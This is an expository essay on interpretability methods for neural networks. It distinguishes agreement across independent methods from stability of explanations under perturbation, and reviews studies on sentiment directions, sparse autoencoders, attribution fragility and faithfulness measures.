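# Two Meanings of Robustness in Interpretability: Agreement Between Independent Methods and Stability Under Perturbation

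## Two meanings of robustness, and the methods they are applied to

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. The finished network therefore consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read, so researchers use indirect methods to explain it. Those explanations can be wrong, and researchers often defend them by calling them robust.

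Interpretability researchers use "robustness" for two different properties. Some mean agreement across methods, or triangulation, where several different methods lead to the same conclusion about a network. Others mean perturbation stability, where one method's explanation hardly changes when the researcher slightly alters the input, the network or the analysis. An explanation can have either property without the other.

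### One finding, two claims of robustness

A language model represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises at each layer. Each list is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and much interpretability research looks for directions in that space that correspond to something a person would recognise.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that runs from negative to positive feeling. They filled a template for short film reviews with adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible" and recorded the activations at those adjectives. They then used five methods to get a direction from the activations. The first subtracted the average negative activation from the average positive one. K-means grouped the activations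 into two clusters without using the labels, and the line between the cluster centres gave the direction. Principal component analysis, also without labels, found the direction along which the activations vary most. The fourth method used the weights of a logistic regression classifier as the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searched for the direction that changes the model's output most when the experimenter swaps its value between a positive and a negative review.

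The five methods found similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small, the least similar pair (K-means and DAS) scored 0.73 and the most similar pair (the difference of averages and logistic regression) scored 0.99. A random direction scored at most 0.024 against any of the five. Tigges and colleagues interpreted the five directions as noisy approximations of a single direction.

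Calling the finding "this direction encodes sentiment" robust could mean that five procedures found the direction. It could also mean that K-means alone would find nearly the same direction if the experimenters replaced a few adjectives, retrained the model from a different random start, or ran the clustering again. The similarity scores test only the first kind of robustness, because they compare one direction per procedure. Rerunning K-means a hundred times would test only the second kind, because the runs could all agree without showing what a classifier would find.

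A little notation keeps the two apart. Write an explanation as E(m, M, x), where m is the method, M the model and x the input, or the set of inputs if the method needs many. Perturbation stability holds m fixed and asks whether

d(E(m, M, x), E(m, M, x′)) is small when x′ is close to x, and

d(E(m, M, x), E(m, M′, x)) is small when M′ is close to M,

where d is some measure of distance between two explanations. A method also has settings, such as a threshold or a random seed, and changing those while keeping the method otherwise the same is a perturbation of the analysis. Agreement holds M and a claim about M fixed and varies m. The boundary between a new setting and a new method is not perfectly sharp. What matters for agreement is whether the two procedures could have gone wrong in different ways, and K-means with a new seed is a poor candidate for that.

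### Four families of method

Feature attribution scores the parts of one input to a model by how much they matter to a chosen output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The simplest versions, saliency maps, compute the gradient of that output with respect to every pixel or token, which is the rate at which the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly. Other versions, such as LIME and SHAP, fit a simpler model that imitates the original near that input and take the scores from the simpler model. Researchers usually display the scores, one per pixel or token, as a heat map. The map indicates which parts of the input matter to the output, but as Barez and colleagues note, it does not show how the model represents those parts or uses them from layer to layer.

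A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs labeled inputs through the model, such as positive and negative reviews or nouns and verbs, and stores the activation a at a chosen layer for each input. The classifier learns to predict the label from a alone, while the model stays unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the positive label as 1/(1 + exp(−w·a)), with the weights w adjusted during training. The researcher then has the probe's accuracy on examples held back from training and the direction of w. Because it provides a direction, a probe could be one of the five procedures for sentiment. High accuracy shows that the information is present at that layer in a form a simple classifier can use, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

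Activation patching intervenes on a model by replacing some of its activations. The experimenter writes pairs of prompts that match in length and form but differ in the word that matters, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The model processes the original prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations. The model then processes the altered prompt, and the experimenter overwrites the activation at one component with the stored one. Experimenters usually measure the effect on the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong next words. If the gap changes a lot, the component matters for the task, and repeating the swap for each component maps where the relevant information travels. A narrower version replaces only the part of the activation along a single direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is a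 + ((a₀ − a)·v)v, where a is the activation on the altered prompt and a₀ is the stored one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need neither labels nor pairs of prompts. The researcher collects a very large number of activations from one layer and trains a second, smaller network to rewrite each as a sum of a few entries from a big dictionary of directions. An encoder φ turns an activation a into a list of coefficients, most of them zero, and a decoder ψ rebuilds a from the list. Training minimises the average of

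‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁.

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance. The method produces a dictionary, often with thousands of directions, and identifies the few that are active on any given token. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a direction is active and names it. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may be illusory or have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

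Researchers also combine the families. *SAE-SSV* (2025), which steers a model's output towards, for example, positive sentiment, passes activations through a trained SAE and keeps the dictionary entries that best separate the two classes. It then trains several linear classifiers on those entries and averages their weights into one direction. A probe built this way inherits the SAE's errors, so its agreement with that SAE would be weak evidence.

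### Why agreement needs a shared claim

The results of the five sentiment procedures were unusually easy to compare. Each was a direction in the same space, so we could compare any two with a single number. But a heat map over words, a probe accuracy of 89 per cent and a patching effect of 0.4 have no common scale, so there is no distance d between them.

The outputs of different methods can still bear on the same claim. For a claim C about the model M, let V(C, e) be the verdict that an output e gives on C (support, evidence against, or neither). Methods m₁ to mₖ agree on C if every V(C, E(mᵢ, M, x)) is support. The difficulty is in defining V. For each method, someone has to specify beforehand which results would count against C, because otherwise any output can be counted as support.

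Whether methods agree can depend on how C is worded. Tigges and colleagues also patched along each of their directions in a larger model, pythia-1.4b. They used the template reviews and 460 pairs they made from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real one-sentence film reviews.

| Direction from | Change in logit difference, template reviews | Change in logit difference, Treebank | Treebank predictions flipped |
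|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

All five methods support the claim that some direction in this model carries sentiment and affects its output, and the random direction shows that the effect is not trivial. Only DAS supports the claim that swapping this direction reverses the model's judgement of most real reviews, and the other four give evidence against it. DAS has an advantage here because it is trained to maximise the patching effect, though its training data did not include the Treebank. The similarity scores came from the first layer of a different model, so the table cannot show how the size of the effect changes with the angle between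 directions. It does show that directions which all count as "the sentiment direction" can differ threefold or more in their effects.

Loose wording makes this sort of mismatch easy to miss. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that words like "feature", "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different estimands (the exact quantities that methods measure) in different papers. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. "Encodes" was one of the verbs responsible. A probing paper and a patching paper may both conclude that a layer encodes sentiment, when the first has shown that sentiment can be read from the layer and the second that changing the layer changes the output. The shared wording makes this look like triangulation, although only one method supports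 each finding.

Passing several tests does not establish a claim that none of them tested. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) concerns attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Even if a head matters to the model's behaviour, carries decodable information and passes a test in which the experimenter removes and then restores its contribution, the paper does not assign it a meaning without an intervention matched to that meaning.

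### Faithfulness

Both kinds of robustness are supposed to be signs of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes. Most authors take the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who distinguished it from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of describing a model as deciding to soften bad news. Readers will find this description easy to believe, but it may have nothing to do with the computation.

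Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, because that would require already knowing what the model computes. Researchers use proxies instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary across tasks and models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance, and requires the model to have been trained on such interventions, so a test that masks words is valid only for a model that has learned from masked text. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), faithfulness tests differ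 in which comparisons they generate, how they assess the model's response to each, and how they combine the results. Calling an explanation faithful without naming the test is therefore nearly as vague as calling it robust.

Some papers go further and treat robustness as part of faithfulness. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, lists among its measures of faithfulness the similarity between a model's attribution scores and those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. In the notation above, that is stability under a change of M. A method that ignored the model entirely would get a perfect score on this measure, and Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some attribution methods return much the same picture after the experimenter randomises the model's weights. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) combines faithfulness, stability and agreement in one passage.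 It argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, and that faithful, robust explanations should then yield insights common to different interpretations. Each step may hold in particular cases, but each needs its own argument, because an argument for the stability step doesn't support the agreement step.

### Woodward's four varieties

Philosophers of science met the same confusion earlier, mostly over economics. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, observed that researchers widely regard robustness as a good thing without noticing how many things the word covers. He distinguished four, for which Thoma (2012), in *On the Robustness of Economic Models*, gives compact definitions:

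- Inferential robustness is the stability of an inference from data to a hypothesis when the auxiliary assumptions change. An economist who re-estimates an effect with different control variables is testing for it.
- Derivational robustness is the stability of a theoretical result when the assumptions used to derive it change. In a standard model of predators and prey, a poison that harms both species raises the number of prey, and the result still follows if the modeller lets some prey hide.
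- Measurement robustness is the stability of a measured value across different methods of measurement. Jean Perrin's thirteen routes to Avogadro's number are the textbook case.
- Causal robustness is the stability of a causal relationship under interventions and changes of background conditions. It belongs to the system under study and not to the study.

Woodward warns that these varieties of robustness differ in why they are valuable and when we should rely on them, so people can carry arguments for one over to another without checking that they apply. Thoma describes a difference that matters a great deal for interpretability. Measurement robustness depends on the methods being independent. If they do not share biases, their agreement would be a strange coincidence unless the answer were right, an argument made influential by the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt.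 Inferential robustness depends instead on how completely the researcher has covered the reasonable alternatives. A thousand specifications can cover all of these alternatives and still share one bad dataset, while two independent instruments may cover very few.

An objection to one kind of robustness may not apply to another. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, accept that a correct statistical model's results may change when variables are added or removed, but deny that this objection applies to derivational robustness. They also reject Woodward's view that derivational robustness gives no further reason to believe a conclusion. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, takes a middle position. He thinks experimental and derivational robustness need separate accounts because an experimental result is itself empirical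 evidence, whereas a new derivation of a theoretical result provides at most indirect empirical support. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, propose reserving "robust" for what remains invariant under at least partly independent derivations and calling the broader notion "solidity". Stability under slight input noise would not by itself make a heat map robust in this sense.

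Agreement across methods is closest to measurement robustness, although a probe and a patching experiment do not measure the same quantity. Thoma's wider version, in which varied and independent sources of evidence support one hypothesis, describes this agreement better.

Inferential robustness is stability under changes of settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a failure of it in circuit discovery, which uses interventions to find the small set of components responsible for a behaviour. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. He varied seven analytic choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and translated each resulting circuit into a standard written claim. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim. Among these, 73.2 per cent of pairs gave different claims, and the median overlap between two circuits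 was 4 per cent. The study covers only one small model and one task, but each setting was defensible, and an analyst who reported a single run would have had no sign that other settings gave different claims.

Stability under changes of input or model does not fit neatly into any one of the four kinds of robustness, because E(m, M, x) depends on both the method and the model. If an explanation stays the same when x becomes x′, the model may be doing the same computation on both inputs, which would be a fact about the model and similar to causal robustness. The method may also be too insensitive to detect a difference. A change in the explanation is just as ambiguous. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that words such as "fail" and "doubt" started out negative along the K-means direction and became positive some layers later when the text negated them, as in "You never fail". The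 reading changed because of one added word, as it should have. Derivational robustness, which concerns what follows from theoretical assumptions, is the least related to either sense.

Some arguments for one kind of robustness do not apply to another. When independent methods agree, it is unlikely that they all made the same error by coincidence. This argument does not apply to a heat map that hardly changes under a hundred small alterations of an image, because a single biased method would be expected to return the same biased map each time. The argument applies better to the five sentiment directions, since the procedures that found them optimise different things and two of them do not use the labels. But all five directions were learned from the same template reviews, and a peculiarity of those reviews could have biased all five in the same way.

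## The view that a good explanation must be stable

Many researchers hold that an explanation must be stable before anyone relies on it, whatever its other merits. They consider a heat map unfit for use if it changes when the image is altered slightly, even though a stable heat map can still be wrong.

The simplest argument for stability is that measurements contain error. A scanner adds noise, a clerk rounds an income to the nearest thousand, and a patient's blood pressure varies with the hour, so the same patient or borrower could have produced many different inputs to the model. If the explanation differs greatly among those inputs, it depends on an accident of measurement. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) cites both measurement bias and deliberate attack as reasons to worry about such instability.

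People also expect similar cases to get similar reasons. Suppose a bank's model refuses two borrowers with nearly identical finances, and the bank tells one that her debts are too high and the other that he changed jobs too recently. Each could reasonably suspect that the bank had made the reason up. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition of stability as "how similar the explanations are for similar instances". It also quotes a narrower definition that covers only minor variations in unimportant features. The narrower definition is more reasonable but harder to apply, because people usually want an explanation in order to learn which features matter.

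People who receive a reason also need to be able to act on it. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who uses a heat map of a pathology slide to decide where to take a biopsy, or who looks for the highlighted features in other patients. Both uses assume that the map holds for slightly different images. More generally, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that an explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near that point, and that only then can someone use it in place of the model to predict what happens nearby. The refused borrower who pays off some debt and applies again relies on this stability.

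For Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, how stable an explanation must be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model may want to trace every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the model and the phenomenon it models needs to know which aspects of the input the model uses consistently across a neighbourhood. For that purpose, they suggest, an explanation may have to be even more stable than the model. This is the most demanding form of the view, and its critics reply that an unstable explanation can be a correct account of an unstable model.

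### Measures of stability

The usual measures alter only the input, so E(x) can stand for E(m, M, x).

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola borrowed a notion from calculus, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change. Their local Lipschitz estimate is

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

The formula gives the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, anywhere in the neighbourhood. A value of 5 means that some neighbour's explanation differs from the original explanation by five times as much as the neighbour differs from the original input. Because the formula takes a maximum, one bad neighbour is enough for a bad score. Categorical data have no small steps, so for those Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola draw x′ only from real examples in the test set. They don't specify an ideal value and use the estimate only to compare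 methods.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

S(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x,

which is simply the largest change in the explanation within the neighbourhood. Their reason has to do with rectified linear units (ReLUs), common components of neural networks that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. The gradient of a single ReLU is 0 on one side of the kink and 1 on the other. For an input 0.001 above the kink, some neighbour just below it has a gradient that differs by 1, so the Lipschitz ratio is about 1,000. For an input 0.000001 above the kink the ratio is about a million, although the explanation has changed by the same amount. Maximum sensitivity is 1 in both cases, and random sampling can estimate it. *Local Additive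 Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, counts it among the measures that have become standard.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate takes no account of the model. It implicitly assumes that the model behaves the same way on x and x′ because the two are close. In a small example, they trained a two-layer network to separate two classes of points and perturbed some of the points slightly. The network gave every perturbed point the same class as before, but its internal representation of some of them lay far from the original and close to the other class. An explanation ought to change for those points. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose three measures with a common numerator, the proportional change in the explanation:

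Δ = ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖, where the division is feature by feature.

- Relative input stability is the maximum of Δ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖, which divides by the proportional change in the input.
- Relative representation stability is the maximum of Δ / ‖(R(x) − R(x′)) / R(x)‖, where R(x) is the model's internal representation of x.
- Relative output stability is the maximum of Δ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, where h(x) is the model's raw output scores.

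The maximum runs over neighbours with the same predicted class, and a small constant replaces any divisor too close to zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

Suppose a credit model's explanation gives debts a score of 0.6 and employment 0.4, and after a small change to the application it gives 0.3 and 0.7. The scores have moved by 50 and 75 per cent, so Δ is √(0.5² + 0.75²), or about 0.9. If the input changed by 1 per cent, this neighbour contributes about 90 to relative input stability, which suggests that the explanation is unstable. But if the model's internal representation changed by 90 per cent, the same neighbour contributes about 1 to relative representation stability, because the explanation changed about as much as the representation did. The proportional numerator makes methods with different scales comparable, but a trivial change to a score that was originally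 close to zero can dominate Δ.

Agarwal and colleagues applied the measures to 100 test points from each of three datasets (on credit risk, bail and income), with 50 perturbed copies of each point. No explanation method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable when they divided the change in the explanation by the change in representation or output.

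### Experiments on fragile attributions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP, which both explain a prediction by querying the model on altered inputs. For each of several tabular datasets, they trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They sampled test points and searched around each one for the neighbour with the largest Lipschitz ratio. In the Boston dataset, they found inputs that were extremely close but had considerably different explanations. The search could call LIME or SHAP only 40 times per point, so it may have missed neighbours with even larger ratios.

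Some of this instability may come from LIME's random sampling rather than the change in input. LIME fits its simple model to a random sample of altered inputs, and Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that it draws a new sample at every call. Two runs on the same input can therefore disagree, even about the sign of a score. Unless the experimenter fixes the random seed, the Lipschitz ratio is large because it divides this sampling noise by a very small distance.

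A comparison on artificial two-dimensional data suggests that stability also depends on the model being explained. LIME and SHAP both gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a two-layer neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested five methods that use gradients, propagate scores backwards through the network or cover up parts of the image. On handwritten digits, random noise barely changed the classifier's confidence but changed the explanations considerably, and dramatically for LIME and the method that covers up patches. On a photograph of a bull mastiff, they searched for the small perturbation that most changed the saliency map. The classifier gave the correct breed almost the same probability on both images (0.7308 and 0.7307), but the two maps were remarkably different. They concluded that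 most of the methods were not robust, and that those that query the model with altered inputs were less stable than the gradient-based ones.

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the most damaging perturbation on a larger scale. They took 512 images that a classifier had labelled correctly and explained each with three methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients (which averages the gradient along a path from a blank reference image) and DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference image backwards through the network). Their attack altered each image in up to 300 small steps, moving every pixel in the direction that most changed the explanation, within a limit on the total change per pixel. They kept only images whose predicted label was unchanged. One version of the attack shifted importance away from the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, and another moved the importance map's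 centre of mass. A targeted version moved the highlighted region from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues' baseline is more relevant to measurement error, because it involves no attacker. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The maps look less changed than that figure suggests, because they report that the noise mostly preserved the overall shape and disturbed small areas within it. The change therefore matters little to a clinician who uses the map to find a general region, but a great deal to one who reads it pixel by pixel.

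They trace the fragility to many dimensions combined with non-linearity. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. For the simplest non-linear model, g(w·x), every feature's score changes by the same proportion,

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

An attacker who shifts each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w·δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and 10,000 equal entries, that sum is 100. A change too small to see in any one pixel therefore adds up to a large change in the scores. But all the scores change by the same proportion, so this model's map only brightens or dims as a whole. A perturbation can rearrange the map only if the network combines several units with different weights.

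Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed how far the rearrangement can go. They chose two images at random, computed the explanation of one, and altered the other to reproduce it. The alteration minimised

‖E(x′) − E*‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where E* is the target explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets how strongly to hold the output still. In one case a picture of a dog ended up with the explanation of a picture of a cat. They ran this on 100 images for each of six methods. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals, every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the vector of output probabilities was of the order of 0.001. They obtained comparable results on three other network architectures.

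Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that give the network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. Moving along a curved surface turns the gradient without changing the output, and the gradient turns faster where the surface curves more sharply. Moving 0.01 along a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by about half a degree, while moving the same distance along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 57 degrees. The surface is flat for the one-unit model g(w·x), so its map never rearranges.

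Dombrowski and colleagues make this exact for networks that replace the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows. If E is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and p₀ are nearby points on the surface, then

‖E(p) − E(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀),

where λ is the strongest curvature in the area, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. On a curved surface, d can be much larger than the straight-line distance, so two images can be almost the same and still lie far apart in the sense that counts here. The theorem is an upper limit. It guarantees stability where curvature is low but does not show that high curvature always produces instability, and it covers only the gradient method. The similar fragility of methods that propagate scores backwards is an experimental result. A practical consequence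 is that reducing the curvature should stabilise the explanation, which is the idea behind remedies that smooth it.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) links the stability of explanations from SHAP and two other methods to the smoothness of the model. It derives a lower bound on how often similar inputs get similar explanations, given how often the model's output changes smoothly between them.

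### Realistic noise

Most errors in real data resemble neither an attacker's perturbations nor random pixel noise. Vascotto and colleagues designed a stability score for ordinary variation in tabular data. It is the average rank correlation between the explanation of an input x and the explanations of at least 100 altered copies with the same predicted class as x. The score therefore depends on whether the features keep their order of importance, not on the size of their importance values.

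The main contribution of Vascotto and colleagues is their way of making the copies. They group the data into clusters of about ten points, take the most central example of each cluster, and move x a little towards one of the central examples nearby. By default, a number moves about 5 per cent of the way, and a category has a 5 per cent probability of switching to the central example's value. Random noise, by contrast, can create combinations that never occur, such as a retired teenager, which the model has not learned how to treat. They expect realistic neighbours to give higher scores than random ones, and they require this of any acceptable score.

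They then sort explanations into three groups. An explanation is robust if its own score is at least 0.80 and the scores of similar examples predict that it would be. If only its own score meets the threshold, the explanation is uncertain, because the input lies in an area where explanations tend to be unstable. Otherwise it is not robust. They chose the default threshold of 0.80 from the distribution of scores, without evidence about which explanations were correct, and it worked well on most of their eight datasets. To validate the score, they check whether three networks of different sizes predict the same class for inputs with high scores. This check can show that a high score marks an easy region of the data, but not that the explanation is right.

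Vascotto and colleagues also applied the stability requirement when choosing which methods to test, leaving out LIME, SHAP and plain gradients because earlier work had found them unstable.

### Small input changes and sparse autoencoders

The same demand applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If an entry in an SAE's dictionary represents a concept, it should stay active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on five SAEs trained on three language models. They asked a language model for 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and compared the most active dictionary entries before and after the replacement.

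After a change of one synonym, between 66 and 73 per cent of the most active entries stayed on the list on average. The overlap was slightly lower with larger dictionaries. For the model Gemma2-2B, it fell from 73.4 per cent with about 16,000 entries to 70.9 per cent with about 65,000, and Gemma2-9B showed a similar drop. Single tokens that Li and colleagues chose to disrupt the list had much larger effects.

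The synonyms never switched a selected individual entry on or off, but this result depends partly on which entries Li and colleagues selected. To test switching off, they picked the five entries with the highest activation, which would have to drop the most to switch off. To test switching on, they picked the five with the lowest, and they suspect that many of those are dead entries that no input can activate. The result therefore supports relying on an SAE's few strongest entries for a text, but it provides little evidence about the many entries of middling strength, which presumably account for most of the turnover.

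Li and colleagues argue that the SAE is mainly at fault, not the language model. After their attacks, probes on the language model's own activations still detected the general topic or sentiment of the text, and the share of misses rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. But a probe for one broad topic can succeed even when much else in the activations changes, so this is only partial evidence that the model's representation was stable.

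Their framework also assumes that the number of edited tokens roughly indicates how much the meaning changed. This is plausible for synonyms but false for an added "never", which changes the meaning so much that an SAE would be defective if its active entries stayed the same.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use perturbations to test whether an SAE's response changes as it should. They match dictionary entries from SAEs for image models to human-labelled concepts, then alter particular attributes to check the match. They also find that larger dictionaries can do worse. The two studies measure different things, but both are evidence against assuming that a bigger dictionary gives more dependable concepts.

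### What a stability score excludes

A good stability score makes it unlikely that an explanation is an accident of one particular reading of the input, but only for the kind and size of noise tested. Ghorbani and colleagues tested influence functions, which explain a prediction by ranking the training examples that contributed most to it. The rankings before and after random noise had a correlation of about 0.8, but a deliberate perturbation of similar size left them essentially uncorrelated. An analyst who ran only the random test would have called these explanations fairly stable. Ordinary noise also comes in several forms, and testing one is no substitute for testing the others. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* describes a study of SHAP that shuffled values, replaced them with the median and added Gaussian noise. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret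 without a description of the perturbations.

Maximum sensitivity does not measure whether an explanation is correct. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation, which returns the same scores for every input, has the best possible maximum sensitivity but tells the user nothing. Among real methods, too, the more stable one is not always the more accurate. Yeh and colleagues measured both properties, using "infidelity" for the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Lower values are better in every column.

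| Method | Sensitivity, handwritten digits | Infidelity, handwritten digits | Sensitivity, ImageNet photographs | Infidelity, ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 2.38 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Square removal | 0.24 | 0.46 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Square removal, which scores pixels by the effect of removing square patches, was the most faithful of these methods on both digits and photographs, but it was the most stable on digits and the least stable on photographs. Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise infidelity, which partly explains its faithfulness but not its change in stability. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found a similar split using models simple enough that the correct explanation is known. LIME appeared to be the least robust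 of three methods but gave the most accurate explanations.

Instability can be evidence of error when an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input. Yeh and colleagues show that the explanation's infidelity must then be large at some point nearby. An explanation's scores are supposed to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. If the scores differ greatly between two neighbouring inputs while the model's responses stay nearly the same, the scores cannot be right at both. Applying this argument requires measuring the sensitivity of both the model and the explanation, but the local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity measure only the explanation's.

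## The view that an explanation should be only as stable as the model

Other researchers prioritise faithfulness. They argue that an explanation should describe what a model computes, so it should change exactly when the computation changes. If the model treats two neighbouring inputs differently, a correct explanation must also differ between them, and requiring it to be more stable than the model would make it incorrect.

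An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but useless, and real explanations can come close to this. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a paper on systems that flag anomalous records, points out that an explanation may keep naming the same features even if they have little influence on the system's output. It therefore treats stability as a useful diagnostic but not as sufficient evidence that an explanation is accurate.

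Yeh and colleagues consider another objection to making explanations less sensitive. Many explanations measure how strongly the output responds to each feature, and that response can change much faster than the output itself. Forcing such an explanation to be stable could make it less faithful and closer to a constant explanation, which would be useless. They think careful smoothing can avoid this.

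### An exact explanation that is unstable

Suppose a fire alarm has two temperature sensors and reports the higher reading:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

Where x₁ is higher, the output equals x₁ and small changes in x₂ don't affect it, so the gradient is (1, 0). Where x₂ is higher, the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1.00. They are √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014, apart, but their gradients are √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, apart. The explanation changes 100 times as much as the input, which is a very poor result on the local Lipschitz estimate.

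Both explanations are exact. At the first point, raising x₁ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, and raising x₂ by 0.005 does nothing. At the second point, the reverse is true. If an engineer used (1, 0) for both points, her explanation would be perfectly stable, but she would check the wrong sensor at the second point.

The example is simple but not unusual. Computing it takes only one ReLU, because max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a large network contains many ReLUs.

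### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues' infidelity measure compares an explanation with the model's actual response to changes in the input. For an explanation E(x) of a model f, it is

the average over I of ( I·E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

- I is a change to the input, with one entry per feature. The researcher chooses which changes to consider and how often each occurs.
- f(x) − f(x − I) is how far the output actually falls when the input changes from x to x − I.
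- I·E(x) is the fall that the explanation predicts. It multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's score and adds up the results.
- Squaring the difference stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, and the average runs over all the chosen changes.

An infidelity of zero means the scores predict the effect of every chosen change. A constant explanation can achieve this at every input only if the model is linear.

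The choice of changes matters a great deal. At the point (1.00, 0.99), the gradient (1, 0) does as follows:

| Change to the input | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted by the gradient | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Lower x₂ by 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set x₁ to 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Set x₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient predicts the effect of small changes perfectly but is badly wrong about the effect of removing x₁, because the second sensor takes over almost immediately. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that, as changes to single features shrink towards zero, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient.

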